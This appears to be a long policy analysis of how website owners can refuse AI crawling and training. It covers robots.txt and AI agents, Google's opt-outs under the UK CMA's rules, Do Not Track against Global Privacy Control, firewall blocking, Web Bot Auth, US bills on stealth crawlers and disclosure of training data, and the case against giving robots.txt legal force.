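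Autonomous agents make both positions harder to defend. Google introduced Google-Agent in March 2026. Someone could ask an agent browsing under that name to collect everything the newspaper has published about housing, and the agent could follow links through 2,000 pages.

If this counts as browsing, one person's request can exempt a crawl of an entire site from robots.txt, even though the agent would be doing what the 1994 convention called a robot's work. An employee of an AI company could make the same request and end up with a dataset. To prevent that, the companies would need to limit how many pages the agent may open, who chooses them or what happens to the copies, and a user's request alone would no longer be enough. Google already interprets "user-triggered" broadly. In November 2026 it added Google-Apps-Script to its list of user-triggered fetchers, although people can use Apps Script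 to write programs that run on a timer.

Requiring agents to obey robots.txt would also have some awkward results. Many online shops close their basket and checkout pages to crawlers because nobody needs to find them in a search engine. An agent that obeyed such a file couldn't buy anything there, even though the shop would like to make the sale. A site could also turn away a blind person's assistant while letting in everyone else's browser. And if the agent runs partly on the user's computer, like the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet, it is hard to distinguish it from the browser.

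Rules that name a fetcher avoid some of these problems. A newspaper that disallows ChatGPT-User by name has made its wishes clear, whereas a shop that blocked all crawlers from its checkout pages years ago was probably not thinking about shopping agents. Companies could reasonably follow rules that name their fetchers, as Anthropic says Claude-User does, at least when their own software chooses the pages.

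### One crawler for search and AI answers

Disallowing Google-Extended does not keep a site out of AI Overviews, the summaries shown with Google's search results, or AI Mode, a Google Search feature that works more like a chatbot. Googlebot collects pages for both, as well as for ordinary search results. Rijo cites BuzzStream's finding that 92.3% of top news sites that blocked Google-Extended still appeared among the sources cited in ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google-Extended applies only to Gemini among those four, so the finding doesn't show that Google ignored the opt-out.

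For years, site owners who wanted to stay out of Google's AI answers had to give up something in ordinary search. They could use the nosnippet tag, which also removes the excerpt below a search result, or the noindex tag, which removes the page from Google altogether. Blocking Googlebot stopped Google from crawling the site's new pages for either search or AI answers.

Site owners can still lose their place in search by accident. Fox warns that Cloudflare customers who choose "Block" for AI training also stop Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot from crawling their sites for search. Choosing "Disallow AI Training" instead avoids this.

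The CMA gained the power to intervene on 10 October 2025, when it designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. On 28 January 2026 it proposed rules on publishers' content, and in March Google announced that it was developing an opt-out from AI features in Search. The CMA imposed its final requirement on 3 June.

Google began testing the opt-out that month. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a Search Console setting that lets owners decide whether their sites can appear in AI search features and help ground the answers. Sites that opt out get no visitors from those features, but Google says it does not use the choice to rank them elsewhere in Search. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would introduce the controls worldwide.

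The new setting does not cover training. On its help page, Google tells owners to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models behind its AI search features. The newspaper would now need different settings for different uses:

| Google's use of the newspaper's pages | How to refuse it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | The noindex tag |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The new setting in Search Console |
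| Grounding in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service | Google-Extended |
| Training Gemini and the models behind AI search features | Google-Extended |
| Helping Search understand the language of queries and pages | No separate setting |

The CMA requires Google to let publishers refuse grounding in AI search features for a single folder or page as well as for a whole site, so the newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its event listings available. Google must not penalise publishers for opting out. It must also credit the sources of its AI answers clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click on their links there.

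Most of these duties came into force on 3 December 2026, and the duty to offer control over single pages follows on 3 March 2027. In June, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that site owners did not yet have the click data they needed to decide whether to opt out. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) mentioned new click data in Search Console on 2 December, the day before the deadline.

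Publishers also won a dispute over fine-tuning. *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Google's claim that fine-tuning on publishers' content carried "no realistic prospect of harm" because it teaches a model how to process information, not what current information to display. Publishers feared that Google could fine-tune on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. The CMA originally left fine-tuning out of the requirement, but the final version includes it.

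Publishers did not get separate crawlers for search and AI. They argued that separation would let them see what Google was collecting for each purpose and make them more confident that it respected their choices. Google called it an extreme remedy. The CMA thought separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but that separation would cost more. It also noted that Google could still pass pages from one internal system to another, so somebody would have to monitor those systems either way. That is true, but separate crawlers would still have let site owners check part of Google's conduct in their own logs. Owners now depend on Google's compliance reports and the CMA's review of them.

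The CMA also allowed Google to keep Google-Extended as a single control for both training and grounding. Google had argued that publishers would be "free-riding" if they accepted grounding for the traffic but refused the training that makes the products possible.

The requirement applies only to AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, although publishers in any country can benefit. If Google did only the minimum, it could leave the newspaper out of answers shown in Leeds and still use its articles in answers for readers in New York. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, but Google's controls work through robots.txt and Search Console, neither of which the illustrator on a social network can use.

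Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that they could not realistically opt out. A newspaper that opts out loses its place in the answer, and Google may draw on a competitor's report instead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) predicted that the proposed package would fail to promote fair dealing, though the CMA later strengthened the publisher rules. The CMA said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it was ready to take further measures, including work on payment for content, if publishers still could not get fair value from Google.

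## Ways to make opt-outs enforceable, and the case against

Companies have also been free to ignore opt-out signals other than robots.txt. Browsers have offered two, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, which tell websites how visitors want their personal data treated. The two work in almost the same way, but websites mostly ignored Do Not Track, while Global Privacy Control now has legal force in California.

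### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, is a browser setting that adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request, asking the website not to track the visitor. By the end of 2012 all the major browsers offered it, but few websites changed their practices. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, spent years trying to agree on what "tracking" meant, without success. Privacy advocates wanted websites to stop collecting data, but many advertisers would agree only to stop showing targeted advertisements. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertisers objected that it no longer reflected the user's choice.

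California's 2013 Do Not Track law only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A website could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored Do Not Track, and many did. Apple dropped the setting from Safari in 2019, and Mozilla dropped it from Firefox in 2025.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) appeared in 2020 and is technically just as simple. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. By then, however, California's Consumer Privacy Act had given residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal information, and regulations under the Act required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request.

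In August 2022 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Sephora had let other companies track its online shoppers in exchange for benefits such as better-targeted advertising, and the state counted this exchange as a sale. Bonta alleged that the company had not told customers about the sale, had ignored GPC signals and had not corrected either failure within the 30 days the law then allowed. Sephora paid $1.2 million. It also had to report to the state on its efforts to honor GPC, according to Mondaq's *CCPA Enforcement California AG Bonta Announces Settlement With Sephora*.

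Global Privacy Control (GPC) succeeded mainly because it lets people exercise a right they already had. Californians can stop a company from selling their personal data by clicking a link on its website, and the signal saves them from doing so on every site. American site owners have no comparable right to refuse AI training, though the European Union's Copyright Directive gives rightholders one.

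California's regulations also specified which opt-out formats count, so Sephora could not argue that its customers should have objected in some other way. European publishers who use robots.txt still face that argument. The European Commission's planned list of accepted protocols would remove much of the doubt about which formats count.

GPC has a definite meaning too, because it uses the statute's definition of a sale. A Disallow line is more like Do Not Track in this respect, since it is about fetching and people disagree about what else it implies. The shared training signal is closer to GPC because it uses a written definition of training, although Google plans to treat it as a refusal of grounding as well.

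Who sends the signal also matters. GPC comes from the browser of the person whose data is at stake, while a robots.txt file comes from whoever controls the website, who may not own the work on it. Hosting companies also add AI rules to their customers' files, which invites the objection advertisers made to Microsoft, that a default setting doesn't reflect the user's choice. For GPC, California answered that choosing a privacy-focused browser counts as choosing to opt out. A lawmaker could apply the same reasoning to a site owner who picks a host for its AI blocking, but hardly to one who never saw the setting.

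The largest gap is in detection. Anyone can turn on GPC, visit a shop's website and check whether the browser still sends data to advertising companies. California's investigators did this with Sephora and, according to the state's complaint, found that the signal made no difference. No comparable test shows whether a company trained on a page, so a law that copied GPC exactly would leave regulators without such easy evidence.

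### Turning the request into a barrier

Site owners can refuse to serve pages to AI bots without waiting for a law. Many websites use a delivery network such as Cloudflare's, which receives visitors' requests before they reach the site's own server and can reject some of them. *Robotcop* (Martinho, Allen and Duarte) describes a Cloudflare tool that reads a customer's robots.txt file, compares it with the AI bot traffic on the site and counts each bot's violations. The owner can press a button to convert the file's rules into a firewall rule, and Cloudflare then rejects requests that robots.txt could only discourage.

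Firewall rules written from a robots.txt file can enforce only the part of an opt-out that concerns fetching. The sample file that Martinho and colleagues use includes a group for Google-Extended, which makes no requests, so a firewall has nothing to reject. The same is true of the shared training signal. The rules also miss any crawler that the file doesn't list.

Some companies now block AI crawlers unless they have permission. In July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owners of newly added sites whether they wanted to admit AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time block AI bots that are not on a list of approved crawlers. This approach covers crawlers nobody has heard of. A robots.txt file can cover them only with a wildcard group, which also turns away unfamiliar search engines.

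When the publisher People Inc. decided to block all bots, it went from blocking about 2,100 user agents (the names that visiting programs give) to more than 30,000. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* reports that this stops tens of millions of scrapes a day. Lindsay Van Kirk, the company's senior vice president of innovation, said that scrapers still get through, usually by falling back on home proxy networks, which route requests through households' internet connections so that each request seems to come from a different family's browser.

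Van Kirk does not expect blocking to stop every scraper. It adds about two seconds to most scrapers' requests and forces them to pay for proxies, which cuts into their profits and should make a licence look cheaper. Making scraping less profitable is a sensible aim for a large publisher with something to sell, but it does much less for a small site that no AI company would pay anyway.

Plagiarism Today's *Why I'm Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* describes the drawbacks of bot filters for a small site. Aggressive filters can turn away people who use VPNs, company networks or Apple's Private Relay, along with useful bots such as those that send email newsletters. Setting up the filters takes expertise or a company like Cloudflare, whereas anyone can copy a robots.txt template. Plagiarism Today had disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, yet its articles were easy to get from every major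 AI company's tools. Its owner suspected that the companies had obtained them elsewhere, perhaps from the Internet Archive, which a firewall would not have prevented either.

The main American training crawlers have obeyed full blocks in the experiments so far, so Plagiarism Today goes too far in concluding that robots.txt "doesn't matter anymore". But Plagiarism Today is right that a site owner who distrusts a particular crawler needs something stronger than robots.txt, which is only a request.

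Owners who install a firewall should still let crawlers read robots.txt, because a crawler that follows the standard treats a refusal of that file as permission to fetch everything. In Europe, an owner who blocks the file might also lose evidence of a rights reservation to use against a company that obtains the pages some other way.

A technical barrier improves the owner's legal position in the United States. Robots.txt fails section 1201's test for an access control, but a filter that tests every visitor may well pass, as the New York ruling on Google's SearchGuard suggests. A block that only checks the name a visitor gives is harder to classify. A scraper can defeat it by changing one line of text, so a court might doubt that it "effectively controls access", though the false name would be good evidence of intent. Under the main anti-hacking statute, technical blocks did not help LinkedIn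 protect its public pages, though a login probably would have.

### Proving which crawler is asking

Firewalls and approved lists depend on knowing who is at the door. At present a site mostly checks the name a crawler gives against the network addresses its operator publishes. Addresses change, though, and operators that rent servers may share them with strangers. Web Bot Auth, the subject of an IETF working group, replaces this check with a cryptographic signature:

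1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on its own website.
2. Its crawler uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and a time after which the signature expires.
3. The site, or its delivery network, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, and each signature's expiry time limits its reuse if someone copies it. OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way. The operator pays for the extra software, and ordinary visitors should not notice any difference.

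A signature identifies a crawler whose operator wants it to be recognised. It does not stop a scraper that leaves its requests unsigned and imitates Chrome, unless the site also rejects unsigned traffic that looks automated, which again requires guessing which visitors are human. A signature also does not show what the operator will do with the page.

The electronic-rights lawyers at EFF worry about what happens if the scheme succeeds. Noble supports the group's work on bots that overload servers but argues that signatures would let sites admit only preapproved crawlers and charge for approval. Large AI companies could pay, but archivists, academics and startups often could not. A site could also exclude critics and competitors as easily as abusive bots. Sites can already do much of this using crawlers' addresses and names, but signatures make it easier and more accurate. The approved lists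 at Reuters and Time suggest that some publishers want to exclude crawlers they haven't approved.

### Laws against anonymous crawlers

Two American bills would require crawlers to identify themselves. The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers crawlers that visit news sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state. A crawler would have to disclose the name and version of its software, the company behind it and every possible use of the content. An operator would break the law by deploying a crawler that doesn't disclose this information, if doing so would burden the news source or cause it economic harm. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

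The legislature passed the bill on 5 June 2026. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, wrote on 13 October that Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. They doubt that a crawler could fit all the required information into a user-agent string, and they say it is unclear what counts as one violation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would apply to all websites. It has a similar disclosure rule and would also prohibit disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service". The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Laurel Lee of Florida introduced the bill on 23 July with two co-sponsors, according to the House, which referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets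 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote the bill.

Neither bill requires anyone to obey robots.txt. A crawler could disclose its name and that it collects text for AI training, ignore every Disallow line and still satisfy the disclosure rule. Publishers argue that identification makes the other remedies work. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that once bots are identified, publishers can block them or sue.

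The duty to state a purpose could matter more than the duty to give a name. If an operator declares that its crawler collects pages for search and then trains on them, a regulator could hold that specific false statement against it. An operator's obvious response would be to list every conceivable use each time. Owners would then learn little, though they could still refuse any crawler whose declared uses included training.

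The New York bill would also let a news organisation that has not yet sued obtain a subpoena ordering a service provider to identify an alleged violator. A court clerk could issue it, and the bill sets no standard of proof. EFF objects that publishers could unmask people without any evidence that they had broken the law. The subpoena may also fail to identify the scrapers it is mainly meant to reach. If a scraper uses a home proxy network, the internet provider can identify only the household whose connection carried the request, and the publisher would have to trace the proxy company from there.

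A third proposal comes from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising. Its draft model law would hold AI companies accountable for ignoring "no crawling" rules in robots.txt, according to *WTF is the IAB's AI Accountability for Publishers Act*.

### Checking what happens after the fetch

None of these measures shows whether a company kept its promises about training. At the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop on AI crawling, participants said the most important cause of distrust was that there was no way to monitor compliance. According to Nottingham and Krishnan, the participants still left enforcement, audits and crawler authentication out of the first round of standards work.

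An auditor with access to a company's records could look for documents in the training data that the company should have excluded. For each document, the company would need to record the page's address, who fetched it and when, and the robots.txt rules in force at the time. Common Crawl archives old robots.txt files, so the auditor would have some independent evidence of what the rules were.

Checking a random sample would show roughly how common violations are across a training set, but it could miss every violation involving a particular site. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 documents from a training set of 5 billion and finds no violations. If the true share of violations were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. The auditor could be fairly confident that the share was no higher than 0.03%. But 0.03% of 5 billion is 1.5 million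 documents, which could include everything a local newspaper has ever published.

A newspaper would do better to search the training data for its own domain. That search finds pages the company labelled with the correct domain, but finding copies from forums or repackaged datasets requires searching for the text itself. Companies will resist giving outsiders this access because the make-up of their training data is a trade secret. A regulator could run the searches and report only the result.

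Owners can also test a model from outside by planting an invented sentence on a page closed to crawlers. If the model can later complete the sentence, the page very probably reached its training data, though the test doesn't show how it got there. If the model can't, the owner learns almost nothing, because models rarely memorise a sentence that appears only once in their training data.

Current disclosure rules require much less detail than this. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. According to LexBlog, the summary includes the data's sources and owners, how the developer collected it, whether it contains copyrighted works and whether any of it is synthetic. The summary only has to be "high-level", so a developer can comply without naming a particular newspaper or mentioning opt-outs.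 The European Union's template is more specific, but only for the largest domains.

Two bills in Congress would go further:

- The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work get a subpoena from a district court clerk. BillTrack50 summarises the developer's duty as disclosing copies of the works it probably used, or records of them. A developer that refused would face a presumption against it, which it could try to rebut, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 7209 (119th) Bill Overview* notes that owners could face sanctions for abusing the process. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on 22 January 2026.
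- The CLEAR Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in February 2026, would not wait for owners to ask. PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to file a notice of the copyrighted works in their training data with the Register of Copyrights before releasing a model, and that the rule would also cover models already on the market. The notices would go into a public database. Owners could sue a developer that failed to file, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026).

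JD Supra's *Prompting Protection* notes that the TRAIN Act would not require routine public disclosure. That makes it cheaper for developers, but copyright owners would need some reason to suspect that their work was used for training before they could use the Act, and most have none. The CLEAR Act avoids this problem but would require developers to submit an enormous filing, since almost every web page contains copyrighted material.

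Both bills address whether a developer used a work, not whether it ignored an opt-out. An owner who learned that a model had been trained on an article would still need to know when the company copied it, because a copy from 2022 does not breach a rule the owner added in 2024. Requiring companies to disclose the date and source of each copy would add little work once they had to keep records, and it would make the disclosure far more useful.

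The table compares the options. The binding signal in the table could be the shared training signal or another that a legislature chose.

| Option | Who must act | What it enforces | How a breach comes to light | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law that makes a training signal binding | Lawmakers, then AI companies | The refusal of training | Audits and lawsuits, since site logs show only fetching | AI companies; people whose work sits behind someone else's signal |
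| Network blocking | Site owners or their hosts | The refusal to serve pages | Firewall logs, for bots the firewall recognises | Site owners; visitors and useful bots that it blocks by mistake |
| Web Bot Auth | Crawler operators and sites | Nothing by itself; it proves identity | An invalid or missing signature | Operators; small crawlers that sites leave off their lists |
| The bills on anonymous crawlers | Crawler operators | Disclosure of identity and purpose | Suspicious traffic, followed by an investigation | Operators, including some researchers and journalists |
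| Audits of training data | AI companies and an auditor | Promises about use | Comparison of training records with old robots.txt files | AI companies |
| The TRAIN Act | Copyright owners, then developers | An answer about particular works | The developer's records, or its refusal to produce them | Owners who have to ask; developers that have to answer |
| The CLEAR Act | Developers | Public notice of the works used | A missing or incomplete notice | Developers |

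Blocking is the only option in the table that an owner can use today without anyone else's cooperation. It is also the most likely to inconvenience people who have nothing to do with AI. A binding signal on training would need audits. Without them, it would depend on the companies' honesty as much as the voluntary signal does.

### The case against legal force

Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive and has worked with robots.txt since its early days, thinks lawmakers should not make it legally binding. In July 2025 he sent the IETF's mailing list a message titled *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*. He wrote that he and others had spent decades fighting off attempts to give the file legal force in the United States. He proposed keeping AI terms out of the standard because adding them "invites people to add it into laws".

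A robots.txt file can poorly represent its owner's policy, as in Kahle's example of the Library of Congress exclusion that nobody could get removed. While robots.txt is voluntary, a careful archivist can recognise a line left over from a server problem in 2009 and disregard it. If the line were legally binding, the archivist would be liable for ignoring an instruction that nobody at the institution meant to give.

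Kahle also argues that robots.txt gives platforms "inappropriate power". If it were legally binding, a social network could forbid uses that its members welcome and then sell permission for those same uses.

Making robots.txt binding could permanently harm archives. In 2017 the Internet Archive announced that it had stopped following robots.txt on American government and military websites, because files written for search engines were leaving gaps in the historical record. Under a binding rule, an official could block crawlers from the folder containing an embarrassing report before the Archive copied it, then take the report down later.

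Researchers and reporters have a similar worry, since the organisations they investigate would write the rules. EFF gives the example of The Markup, a nonprofit news site that studied whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup disguised its crawlers as ordinary Firefox browsers to get the same results as shoppers. ProPublica simulated an Amazon customer for a similar investigation. EFF adds that Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation on its platform.

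These examples count more against the federal bill than the New York one, which protects only news sources and would not have covered Amazon. Under the federal bill, a company could argue that an unflattering investigation was likely to "burden" its "commercial operation". In August 2026 EFF nevertheless asked Hochul to veto the New York bill, arguing that narrow technical measures against overaggressive crawling would deal with the strain on servers without ending anonymity. Such measures may deal with the strain, but they don't address the owner's other complaint, because a crawler that fetches one page a minute can still collect a whole archive for training without straining the server.

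New search engines would also suffer. Many robots.txt files allow Googlebot by name and block all other crawlers, often because Google was the only search engine the owner had in mind. Apple and Amazon avoid this problem by having their search crawlers follow the rules written for better-known ones. A law requiring strict compliance would make that practice illegal, and a new search engine would have to ask each site for the permission Google received years ago.

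An owner who wants some control may not want a prohibition. *The AIETF arrives, and not a moment too soon* is a blog post by a researcher who runs a website and also crawls the web for conservation science. The researcher wants AI companies to train on the site's text and asks only for some say over how much bot traffic to pay for, which robots.txt has no standard way to express.

Most of these objections concern a law that would make every line of every robots.txt file binding on every crawler. A legislature could instead impose a duty only on companies that train commercial AI models, and only where a site uses a signal that expressly refuses training. That duty would be narrower than Europe's rules, which also exempt scientific research but cover businesses such as media monitors.

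A narrow duty would almost completely answer Kahle's point about old files. Nobody wrote a refusal of generative AI training in 2009, and under Kelley's draft an old wildcard rule does not count as one. The Internet Archive could still preserve pages, The Markup could still study Amazon, and a new search engine could still follow the rules for Googlebot, since none of them would be training a commercial model on what they collected. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a nonprofit that gives its dataset to companies, as LAION did.

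The objection about platforms is harder to answer. A law could recognize opt-outs only from rightsholders, as the European Directive does, but a company crawling billions of pages cannot find out who they are and would probably obey every opt-out it found. Lawmakers could require large platforms to let each member allow or refuse AI training and to publish that choice with the member's posts. California has done something similar for GPC by requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

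A narrow duty that covers only new copies could also protect the largest developers, which least need it. They collected much of the web before owners knew how to refuse, and they could keep using text that a startup founded in 2027 could not lawfully collect. Applying opt-outs whenever a company trains a new model, regardless of when it copied the text, would hold both to the same rule. It would also be more expensive, since developers would have to check current preferences for everything they hold. One AI vendor at the 2024 workshop seemed unworried about running short of text, saying that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many owners opted out.

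Opponents of making opt-outs legally binding also have to account for site owners who block crawlers when their requests carry no weight. Some workshop participants told Nottingham and Krishnan that distrust was the main reason sites were blocking AI crawlers' addresses, and several feared that the collateral damage would end up "locking down the Web". A firewall can't apply a research exemption, so it also blocks archivists who could lawfully have ignored an opt-out from commercial training.
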